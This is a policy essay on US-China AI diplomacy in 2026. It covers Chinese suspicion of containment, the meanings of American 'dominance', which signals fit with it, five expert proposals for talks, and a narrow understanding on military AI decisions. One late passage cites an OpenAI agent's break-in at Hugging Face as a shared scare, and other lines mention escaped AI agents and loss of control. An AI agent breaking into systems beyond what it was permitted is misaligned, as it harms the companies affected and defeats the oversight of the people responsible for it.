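Some Chinese observers see that American agencies disagree. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From technological change to global governance"), finds deep contradictions inside the US government over who controls AI, since the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while American forces reportedly use generative AI to select targets. A reader like Zhou might forgive one agency for acting against an American promise, but might also doubt that any single agency can keep a promise on behalf of the others.

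### Is the suspicion sincere?

A sceptic could say that Chinese officials understand that some Americans fear AI, and that they talk about containment because they want the chip controls lifted. If so, more proof of good intentions would achieve nothing, and only easing the controls would be enough.

The history of the talks gives this view some support. In Geneva the Chinese delegation soon turned from AI risks to export controls, and Chinese ministries have objected to nearly every restriction since. But in 2026 China agreed to a dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding on military decisions while the main controls stayed in place. Chip controls were absent from the May summit. So the strong version of the sceptical view, in which China withholds all cooperation until it gets chips, doesn't fit the record. China could still be withholding more demanding cooperation, such as limits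 on its own developers, but nobody has tested that.

Complaints alone can't settle the question, because sincere and tactical suspicion sound the same. Behaviour is more useful:

| What to watch | If the suspicion is sincere | If it is mainly tactical | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US offers more chips | Officials look for a catch | Complaints about motives fade | China discouraged its developers from buying the H200 |
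| The US binds its own developers but offers no chips | Officials become more open to safety proposals | They go on asking for chips | None |
| A safety proposal has nothing to do with chips | Suspicion appears there too | Officials raise few objections | Li suspected testing and verification as well |
| Officials speak among themselves | They express the same fears | They admit that the Americans are worried about AI | Almost nothing public |

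China's discouragement of H200 purchases is the most interesting evidence that its suspicion is sincere, since a government that only wanted chips should have welcomed them. But China also wants to protect its own chipmakers, and the H200 is not the chip it most wants, so it might have discouraged purchases even if its suspicion were tactical. If the probability of its doing so were 0.8 under sincere suspicion and 0.6 under tactical suspicion, someone who began with even odds should put the chance of sincerity at only about 57%.

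Chinese suspicion is probably part sincere and part bargaining tactic, and the proportions may differ between a trade negotiator and a scientist. The US has to answer sincere suspicion with evidence of its motives and bargaining with concessions, which need not reveal anything about those motives.

The second row of the table offers the cleanest test, which the Chinese state broadcaster suggested when it asked the US to prove that its rules bind American companies. Congress could pass a law that binds them without easing the chip controls. If Chinese officials then became more willing to discuss limits of their own, that would be good evidence that they had meant what they said. If they acknowledged the law but then just asked for chips, the sceptic would have a much stronger case.

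## What US policy means by AI dominance

The US government would have to send any of these signals while its declared aim is dominance in AI. President Trump has used the word "dominance" since his first week back in office, and his administration has pursued it both by allowing chip sales to China and by stopping Chinese companies from renting chips.

### The order, the plan and what they bind

The commitment to dominance comes from the president, not from Congress. The closest statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, sets the milder goal of continued American leadership in AI research and development.

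Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. The order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and gives national security, a more competitive economy and human flourishing as the reasons. It defines artificial intelligence but not dominance, and it does not mention China, chips or export controls.

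The part of Trump's order that took effect immediately required agencies to review everything they had done under President Biden's AI order, which Trump had revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of dominance. Under its last clause, Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

The order also called for a plan, and in July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. In the introduction, Trump's advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, who is also secretary of state, wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and described the plan's contents as policy recommendations. The plan does not bind companies, but agencies have acted on parts of it. For instance, it recommends that the Commerce Department's testing centre study Chinese frontier models and publish the results, and the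 centre did this with DeepSeek two months later.

Later documents repeat the theme. A December 2025 White House order against state AI laws begins by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The White House said in its National Security Strategy, published around the same time, that it wanted American technology and standards, in AI and other fields, to drive the world forward. The June 2026 memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence has more practical force than the plan because it binds agencies and their suppliers.

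| Kind of text | Example | Whom it binds | How the US can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National AI Initiative Act, 2020 | The government | Congress passes another law |
| Order or memorandum | Executive Order 14179; the June 2026 memorandum | Federal agencies, and suppliers through their contracts | A president revokes it |
| Plan | AI Action Plan | Nobody directly | The White House replaces it or ignores it |
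| Remark | Trump's speech in Shenzhen | Nobody | The speaker says something else |

### What Trump and Bessent said in the autumn of 2026

Remarks have the least legal force, but they are the most recent evidence of what Trump wants, and he can veto any AI bill.

On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, reporters asked Trump about AI during a trip to Ireland. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He also conceded that "we can put guardrails", but did not name any.

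On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Xi sounded more open to limits that day, saying the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

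Late the next evening, the White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Neither restricts a model, so the announcement didn't contradict Trump's post. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

Reports of Trump's speech in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on what he opposed. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), which carries the White House pool reporters' version, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation" that would control and stifle AI. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) says instead that he opposed "globalist" efforts, as does a longer Turkish report, Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci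 düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) ("Trump opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI at the APEC summit in China").

Trump was rejecting strong rules from anyone, including Congress, if he said "robust", but only international rules if he said "globalist", which would leave room for American ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, because he was addressing foreign leaders and two news agencies separately reported that word. He also called AI "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and governments had to manage them very carefully. China's Foreign Ministry recorded him as calling for cooperation on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

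In his New York speech of 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest official account of how dominance and cooperation might fit together. He said that advances in AI would require new kinds of risk management, and that the US and China should show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also said that nobody should have illusions about their differences, and that the US wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times.

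In the spring, Bessent had written on social media that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard", Transformer reports. The post and the speech are compatible if Bessent thinks the US should lead on safety and China should follow. A Chinese official might find the speech more welcome but would have good reason to take the post into account.

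### Five aims under one word

Officials use "dominance" for at least five aims, each with its own support in the texts.

| Aim | Official words | Where |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in the capability of models | "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" | AI Action Plan |
| Worldwide use of American chips and models | "the gold standard for AI worldwide" | AI Action Plan |
| Denying rivals the means to catch up | "Strengthen AI Compute Export Control Enforcement" | AI Action Plan, a heading |
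| Military superiority | "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" | June 2026 memorandum |
| Freedom from rules set by others | "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" | AI Action Plan, a heading |

Only denying China AI technology is containment by definition. The US could try to build the best models by funding research and power stations, without hindering Chinese developers. Selling American chips and models abroad takes customers from Chinese companies, but that is ordinary commerce unless the US also pressures other countries to refuse Chinese products.

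Military superiority is closer to containment because it is relative. A government can achieve it by strengthening its own forces or by weakening a rival's. When the White House released its AI Action Plan, David Sacks said the US had to win the AI race "to remain the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025)). If that is the goal, fast Chinese growth is a threat even if no Chinese company misuses a model.

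Freedom from others' rules does not slow China, but it makes joint limits harder to agree on, because any limit that binds both countries is partly set by someone else. The plan's introduction suggests that American officials object less to global rules than to foreign ones. The three advisers expected whoever had the largest AI ecosystem to "set global AI standards".

### Where the aims conflict

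Chip sales cause the clearest conflict. Selling Nvidia's H200 to China helps spread American technology but gives Chinese developers computing power that the export controls are meant to deny them. This conflict reflects two ideas of what winning means. According to Transformer, many Biden officials thought that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) would gain a lasting advantage, so they considered it essential to keep chips from China.

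Several of Trump's advisers doubted that such AI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought the US would win if the world ran "on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. He would therefore rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Rubio also wanted to ensure that "the world continues to run on American technology", according to a White House (2025) press release.

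The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025) saw the plan as a marked shift from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it. The shift was incomplete even in the plan itself, which also recommends enforcing the chip controls more strictly and closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The November 2026 rule put more weight on denying access and less on sales. It may lead some data centres in Malaysia or Brazil to look for suppliers other than Nvidia.

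Open models create another conflict. The White House wants American open-weight models to become global standards and describes them in the plan as having "geostrategic value". But Chinese developers could also download those models and learn from them. A more capable American open model better serves the aim of worldwide use, but it also does more to reduce the American lead.

American companies can also lose sales if the US avoids foreign rules. American developers have to comply with the EU's AI Act to sell their models in Europe, and buyers elsewhere may want proof that a model is safe. If the US refuses to discuss common standards, some of these buyers could become more interested in Chinese models. While Trump rejects global rules for American companies, the US tells data centres in other countries which customers they may serve. Chinese diplomats have already complained about this.

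It is also unclear when the US would have won. When the plan appeared, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that the US can't easily tell this, or whether winning is worth it, without knowing where the race leads. A contest for customers can go on indefinitely with China as a strong competitor, but "Whoever wins AI wins" implies a decisive finish. A government that expects one has more reason to hold its rival back beforehand.

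### How far practice departs from the slogan

The administration has licensed chip sales to China, arranged to check powerful models before release and opened a dialogue with China. The chip sales depart from the aim of denying China advanced chips but serve the aim of having the world use American technology. The checks have some basis in the plan, which recommends that the government be at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models and promises in its introduction to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". The dialogue has less basis in the plan, whose chapter on diplomacy is mostly about exports to allies, stricter controls and countering Chinese influence.

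The checks are the biggest change. Trump used them to bring back part of the Biden testing policy he had revoked in January 2025, in a narrower and voluntary form. He did not have to amend the policy of dominance to do so.

In the 2025 order, dominance is only a means to other ends, including national security, which supports the view that the slogan leaves room for restraint. A president could argue that an AI agent breaking into American government systems would harm national security, and then justify a limit on developers as part of keeping the lead. Bessent's phrase about the responsibilities of leadership also supports this reading.

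On this view, the word "dominance" is meant mainly for an American audience, and China should read little into it. Suppose, for illustration, that a US government sincerely worried about AI would use the word with probability 0.8, because voters and Congress like to hear it, and that one seeking containment would use it with probability 0.95. If China initially thought there was a 20% chance that the US was sincere, hearing the word should lower that to about 17%.

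The other view is that the restraint is temporary and tactical. None of it binds the government. Officials approve chip sales case by case, developers can decline the checks, and the US can leave the dialogue whenever it likes. Each measure also has a motive unrelated to shared danger. The chip sales bring in revenue, the checks help protect American networks, and the dialogue helps preserve a trade truce. Trump has also repeatedly cited the American lead as his reason for resisting guardrails, which suggests he would drop any restraint that threatened that lead.

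The two views imply different decisions when restraint would put the American lead at risk. Suppose the government's testers found a dangerous ability in a new American model just as a Chinese developer was about to overtake the Americans. Asking the company to hold the model back would favour the first view, while letting the release go ahead would favour the second. No such case is on the public record, and because the testing is largely secret, China might not learn of one.

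Until there is better evidence, a cautious Chinese official should probably plan on the second view. China could lose a lot by trusting American restraint that later ends, and the American texts contain no promise that it will last. But the word "dominance" is not proof of containment, since most of the aims it covers do not require holding China back.

The word "dominance" may also weaken the people in China who most want limits on AI. The plan came out shortly before a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting there brought up the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

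## Which signals are compatible with dominance

An administration committed to dominance will be reluctant to send any signal that would weaken its dominance. But if it sends only signals that leave its dominance intact, a government pursuing containment could send the same ones, so China would have little reason to change its mind.

These signals conflict with dominance less than they seem to, because officials use "dominance" for several aims: a lead in capability, worldwide use of American technology, denying rivals the means to catch up, military superiority, and freedom from rules set by others. A signal can set back one of these aims without harming the rest. To address China's fear of containment, the US has to stop denying it some of the means to catch up. To address the fear of coercion, the US has to give up some of the military advantage it could use to threaten China. It can do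 both and still try to build the best models and sell them everywhere.

### Giving up denial while keeping the lead

In an illustrative case, two possible US governments both want dominance, and each loses 2 points for every unit of technical lead or market share it gives up. Only the containing government also values denial, and it loses 5 points for each unit of denial it gives up. As in the earlier example, being believed is worth 10 points to the sincere government and 6 to the containing one.

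If the US limited its developers enough to give up two units of its lead, a sincere government and an insincere one would each lose 4 points. Both would accept that loss, so China couldn't tell which one it was dealing with. If the US had to give up four units instead, only the sincere government would accept the limit, but it would lose much of its lead.

Suppose the US instead let Chinese companies rent more computing power for commercial work. It would give up two units of denial and, because Chinese developers would progress faster, one unit of lead. It would gain one unit of market share. The sincere government would break even before counting the benefit of being believed, while the government seeking containment would lose 10 points and therefore refuse.

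In practice, sincere governments are harder to tell apart from those seeking dominance. A sincere government might also want to deny China computing power, because it feared the Chinese armed forces or thought a longer lead would give American developers time to be careful. Renting out computing power would then have drawbacks for it too, so China could conclude less from a refusal. The US could reduce those drawbacks by keeping its restrictions on identifiable military users.

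### The signals against the five aims

The table compares each signal with the five aims. "Narrower reading" marks a signal that fits only if dominance means having the best models, the most customers and forces strong enough to defend the US and its allies, without holding China back or refusing all outside scrutiny.

| Signal | Lead in capability | Worldwide use | Denial | Military superiority | Freedom from others' rules | Verdict |
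|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law requiring audits and tests before release | Short delays | May reassure buyers | No cost | No cost if it exempts military use | No cost, since Congress writes it | Compatible |
| Binding ceiling on American models | Gives it up | Chinese rivals catch up | Controls achieve less | Costly if it covers the Pentagon | Costly if China helps to set it | Contradicts the policy |
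| Leaving safety out of the reasons for chip controls | No cost | No cost | No cost | No cost | No cost | Compatible |
| No new restrictions just before talks | No cost | No cost | A few weeks' delay | No cost | No cost | Compatible |
| Published limits on the controls | Shrinks somewhat | More sales and rentals | Costly | Small cost if military users still need licences | No cost if BIS writes the limits | Narrower reading |
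| Chips for safety | Shrinks faster | More sales | Gives up much of it | Costly, since armed forces can use the chips | The US takes on duties to China | Contradicts the policy |
| Exchanging test methods | No cost if test questions stay secret | No cost | No cost | No cost | No cost while it is voluntary | Compatible |
| Ordinary accounts for Chinese testers | Small risk of copying | A few more customers | Small cost | No cost | No cost | Compatible |
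| Official tests with safeguards off and published results | Small risk of copying | Bad results lose customers | Small cost | Small cost if hacking and weapons are off limits | Chinese officials judge American models | Narrower reading |
| Supervised access to a model's internal workings | Design secrets may leak | Bad results lose customers | Costly | Costly for models the Pentagon uses | Chinese officials judge American models | Contradicts the policy |
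| Tests by a third party | Little cost | Bad results lose customers | No cost | Small cost | An outsider judges American models | Narrower reading |

Most of the compatible signals are weak, as the theory predicts. They can still be worth sending to avoid doing damage. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw the new chip curbs as one of the threats to the détente.

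A law requiring audits and tests is the most useful of the compatible signals, because it would burden American companies and the Chinese state broadcaster has asked for proof that rules bind them. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) suggests a version that would be more informative to China. A neutral technical body would set standards for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and authorised auditors would test every model against them, including open Chinese ones. Cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face would be allowed to host a foreign open model only if it passed.

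MacCarthy offers this as an alternative to each country banning the other's models. The US would have to choose between competing with Chinese models on price and quality and keeping them out. If a Chinese model passed, officials could no longer cite safety as a reason to exclude it. A government that preferred exclusion would dislike that and could write the standards so that Chinese models failed, so the neutrality of the technical body matters a great deal.

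A binding ceiling is the signal least compatible with dominance. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we won't allow that to happen, frankly", referring to attempts to "control and stifle" AI, according to IANS. A later president could accept a ceiling in return for a Chinese one, but would have to give up the aim of leading in capability while it lasted.

Trading chips for safety contradicts dominance less obviously, because the US already sells Nvidia's H200 to China under licence. But China hardly orders any, so an offer of more would probably interest nobody in Beijing, even though it would fit US policy. Beijing would be interested in better chips, but offering them would break that policy. Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line" (AsiaOne).

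The most promising signals are those that are compatible with dominance only on a narrower reading of the term, because a sincere government could send them and one trying to contain China would regret sending them. Trump could adopt that reading without amending his 2025 order, which mentions neither China nor export controls. He would have to depart from parts of the AI Action Plan, which is not binding, and have BIS loosen its November rule. The June memorandum is harder to reconcile with that reading, because it promises a "decisive" advantage over every adversary, which is hard to interpret as defence alone.

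Officials currently show little sign of moving this way. In the same interview, Bessent called the curbs on remote access an achievement. Publishing test results may be the easiest of these signals to defend in Washington, because American models could do well. The Commerce Department's testers found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far easier to manipulate than American ones, so a fair comparison might win American companies customers. But that would also make the offer easier to make for a government that cared only about sales, so China would learn less from it.

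### Five policies and what each wants China to believe

American experts have proposed several ways to combine competition with work on safety. They disagree about chips, how ambitious the talks should be, and what Chinese leaders would have to believe for the policy to work.

#### Maximum pressure

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay written before the May summit, McGuire recommends limiting talks to safety and tightening export controls in a "maximum pressure" campaign. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. He estimates that the US leads by eight months and thinks much tighter controls could extend that to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then have reason to accept limits, because it would benefit from even modest constraints on far stronger American models, and that it would comply for fear that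 the US would catch and punish violations.

McGuire wants Chinese leaders to believe that they can't catch up and can't cheat unnoticed, which doesn't require them to trust American motives. But a threat works only if the other side expects to be better off complying. If the US would keep tightening its controls whatever China did, China would gain nothing by keeping an agreement, and a growing American lead would make any assurance that the US would hold back harder to believe.

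McGuire also says an agreement today would be impossible to verify. He relies on better American models to detect cheating later, but doesn't explain how they would find a hidden training run. He openly wants to hold China back, so Chinese officials would be right to call his policy containment, even though its long-term aim is safety.

#### Modest technical exchange

In their Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls out of the talks. They propose an exchange between experts rather than the agreed constraints McGuire hopes for, since pursuing constraints would turn the talks into an arms negotiation.

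They want China to believe that the talks have no hidden purpose, so they advise against pressing it to restrict its open models. China would see that as a covert attempt to hold back its industry. Their model is the 2024 US-China statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They argue that each government kept humans in charge for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

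An exchange like this can begin with very little trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines and limits on releases until regular contact has restored a minimum of trust. But new chip restrictions can erode trust faster than expert meetings build it, even when the two subjects are on separate agendas.

#### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls trust between the superpowers "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He proposes that the two countries work on safety in parallel, with a binding agreement as a bonus. He wants each side to become confident that the other understands the technology and its dangers, without having to believe that the other's intentions are good.

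Sheehan's reason is that Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a risk "very seriously", but over several meetings experts can often tell whether the other side has put real work into the problem. Expertise is therefore a modest costly signal, since a government would have to do much of the work to sound as if it had. But it is evidence of concern for safety, and a government can be concerned about safety and still practise containment. Sheehan also admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

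#### Pacing the frontier

The Center for American Progress asks for the most ambitious talks. It wants the two governments to discuss how to "pace the frontier", meaning to moderate the speed of AI development, as more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had urged in an open letter. Before the September session it proposed:

- an emergency channel for AI
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
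- a regular working group on pacing
- open publication of research on keeping models under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control

The governments have agreed on the channel and on further talks, though not on pacing.

The Center expects Chinese leaders to act out of fear for their own rule. An uncontrolled model that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party, and the Party probably thinks such a model is more likely to come from a hurried American company than from a Chinese one. The Center argues that this self-interest is enough without mutual trust.

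That seems right for starting a conversation. But in an actual slowdown, each country would have to trust or verify that the other had slowed down too. The Center leaves that to the working group. To ease the fear of containment, the slowdown would also have to be a ceiling rather than a freeze.

#### A deal for the president

Trump said in his inaugural address that he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker, and Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest in *America First Meets Safety First* that an AI deal with China could define his legacy. They think his preference for deals over shared values could help, since a president who cares less about spreading a liberal international order has fewer quarrels with Beijing.

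Brundage and Werner want the US to reassure Chinese leaders that it won't use AI to undermine their authority at home. They warn that leaders who feared this might cut corners on safety or even go to war. Of the five policies, this reassurance depends most on what China believes about American intentions. The two countries would make their commitments verifiable, probably by tracking computing power, so China would not have to take compliance on trust.

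A president who wants credit for a deal has a reason to keep it alive that is unrelated to dominance. But the next president won't get that credit, and a president who wanted to contain China might enjoy a diplomatic triumph just as much as one who didn't. Brundage and Werner also suggest that the US government pay to fix security flaws in open-source software used worldwide. This would be a good use of money but a weak signal, because American companies depend on the same software.

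US policy this autumn drew on several of these proposals, combining modest talks with pressure on China. In his 10 November speech, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews, and he expected an exchange of testing practices much like the one MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Six days later the government tightened the chip controls, as McGuire had urged.

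### Promises from a country that wants to stay ahead

A sceptic in Beijing could dismiss all five policies by arguing that a country seeking lasting supremacy can't credibly promise restraint, because it will break the promise as soon as its supremacy is in danger.

Bessent's public statements support this sceptic's view. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the race, and that if it pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews (2026), *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*). Taken literally, this means no penalty could ever be large enough to deter the US from breaking a promise.

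Even a government that seeks dominance could keep some promises. Suppose it values its lead at 100 and would lose 10 by breaking its word. It will break any promise if keeping it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the lead. It would probably break a general promise never to use AI to hold China back. But keeping a promise to report escaped AI agents might carry only a 1% chance of the US losing its lead, so the government would do better to keep that promise.

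McGuire points out that in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Brundage and Werner note that the two countries competed for nuclear dominance for decades while signing such agreements. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Both countries could therefore keep developing warheads, and neither had to believe that the other had given up on supremacy.

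This reply holds for particular dangers but not much beyond them. A Chinese official could believe an American promise about escaped AI agents and still expect tighter chip controls the following month. AI also makes it harder to find dangers that both countries can separate from their rivalry. A nuclear test ban could leave the rest of the arms race alone, but AI's ability to hack is both a shared danger and a weapon that each government wants.

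McGuire doubts that China would follow the Soviet example in any case. Chinese leaders never experienced a crisis like the one over Cuba, which gave American and Soviet negotiators a visceral sense of what they had to prevent. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have blamed the Soviet Union's decline partly on its concessions. People who hold this view might see an American concession as a trap and would be wary of reciprocating.

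The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face is probably the closest thing to a shared scare so far, although it harmed companies and didn't bring any countries close to war. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details and answer questions. This would embarrass OpenAI but give up little of the American lead. It might also persuade Chinese officials that the fear is real more effectively than a general warning would.

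### The understanding on military decisions

Bessent counts the November understanding on military AI among the major achievements of Trump's trip. It is a narrow promise of the kind competitors can keep, so it is a useful test of how much China can learn from such promises. The answer depends on which of Bessent's versions is accurate.

Both countries would lose something under the broad version, which covers "any military decisions" that AI makes. Automatic defences against incoming missiles may have only seconds to react, and a drone that loses radio contact can't receive permission to fire. American commanders would be giving up speed while the Pentagon is trying to gain it under a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed early this year.

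The narrow version, which covers only a "major military operation", requires the two governments to give up almost nothing, because neither is known to want software that starts wars by itself.

The US also has its own reasons to want human checks. China Central Television's *中美AI“拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'turning point' for US–China AI?") recounts a CNN report from September about American forces that prepared to board a merchant ship because a chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer looked into the intelligence just before they acted and found that an analyst had used AI to produce it. The case also exposes a weakness in the understanding, because a human analyst was involved from the start and the mistake was caught only when a second person checked.

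Part of the understanding was not new either. According to the same Chinese programme, Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, in addition to making their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. McGuire predicted this spring that nuclear weapons would probably remain "a class of one", the only military field in which the two countries would forgo the advantages of AI. The broad version would prove him wrong, but the narrow version doesn't, because it lets both armed forces use AI in everything short of the decision to launch a major operation.

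China has not clearly confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English account of the meeting, says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. The longer Chinese account does not mention them either, although it says Trump proposed more cooperation on "super intelligence".

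This silence is not a denial. On 24 September, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry to confirm Bessent's claim that the two sides had agreed on an emergency line for AI incidents. According to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026) ("Has China agreed to a US–China AI safety dialogue mechanism?"), the spokesperson declined and suggested asking the responsible department. China announced the channel soon afterwards. Still, a government loses little by breaking a promise it hasn't publicly acknowledged, so the understanding does not yet bind China.

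China learns very little about American intentions from US agreement to the narrow version. Suppose a sincere US government would have a 95% chance of agreeing, and one seeking containment a 90% chance. If China initially thought there was a 20% chance that the US was sincere, the agreement should raise that to about 21%. American officials can learn just as little from China's agreement.

The two governments could make the understanding a better signal by defining what counts as a "major" operation and naming the weapons that must wait for a human decision. The US could write its part into the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump's June memorandum ordered officials to update. A government that wanted to coerce China would be reluctant to rule out large attacks in which AI chose the targets, while one that mainly wanted to deter an attack would be more able to accept the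 limit if China published the same rule. But neither country could easily check whether the software in the other's weapons waited for a person.
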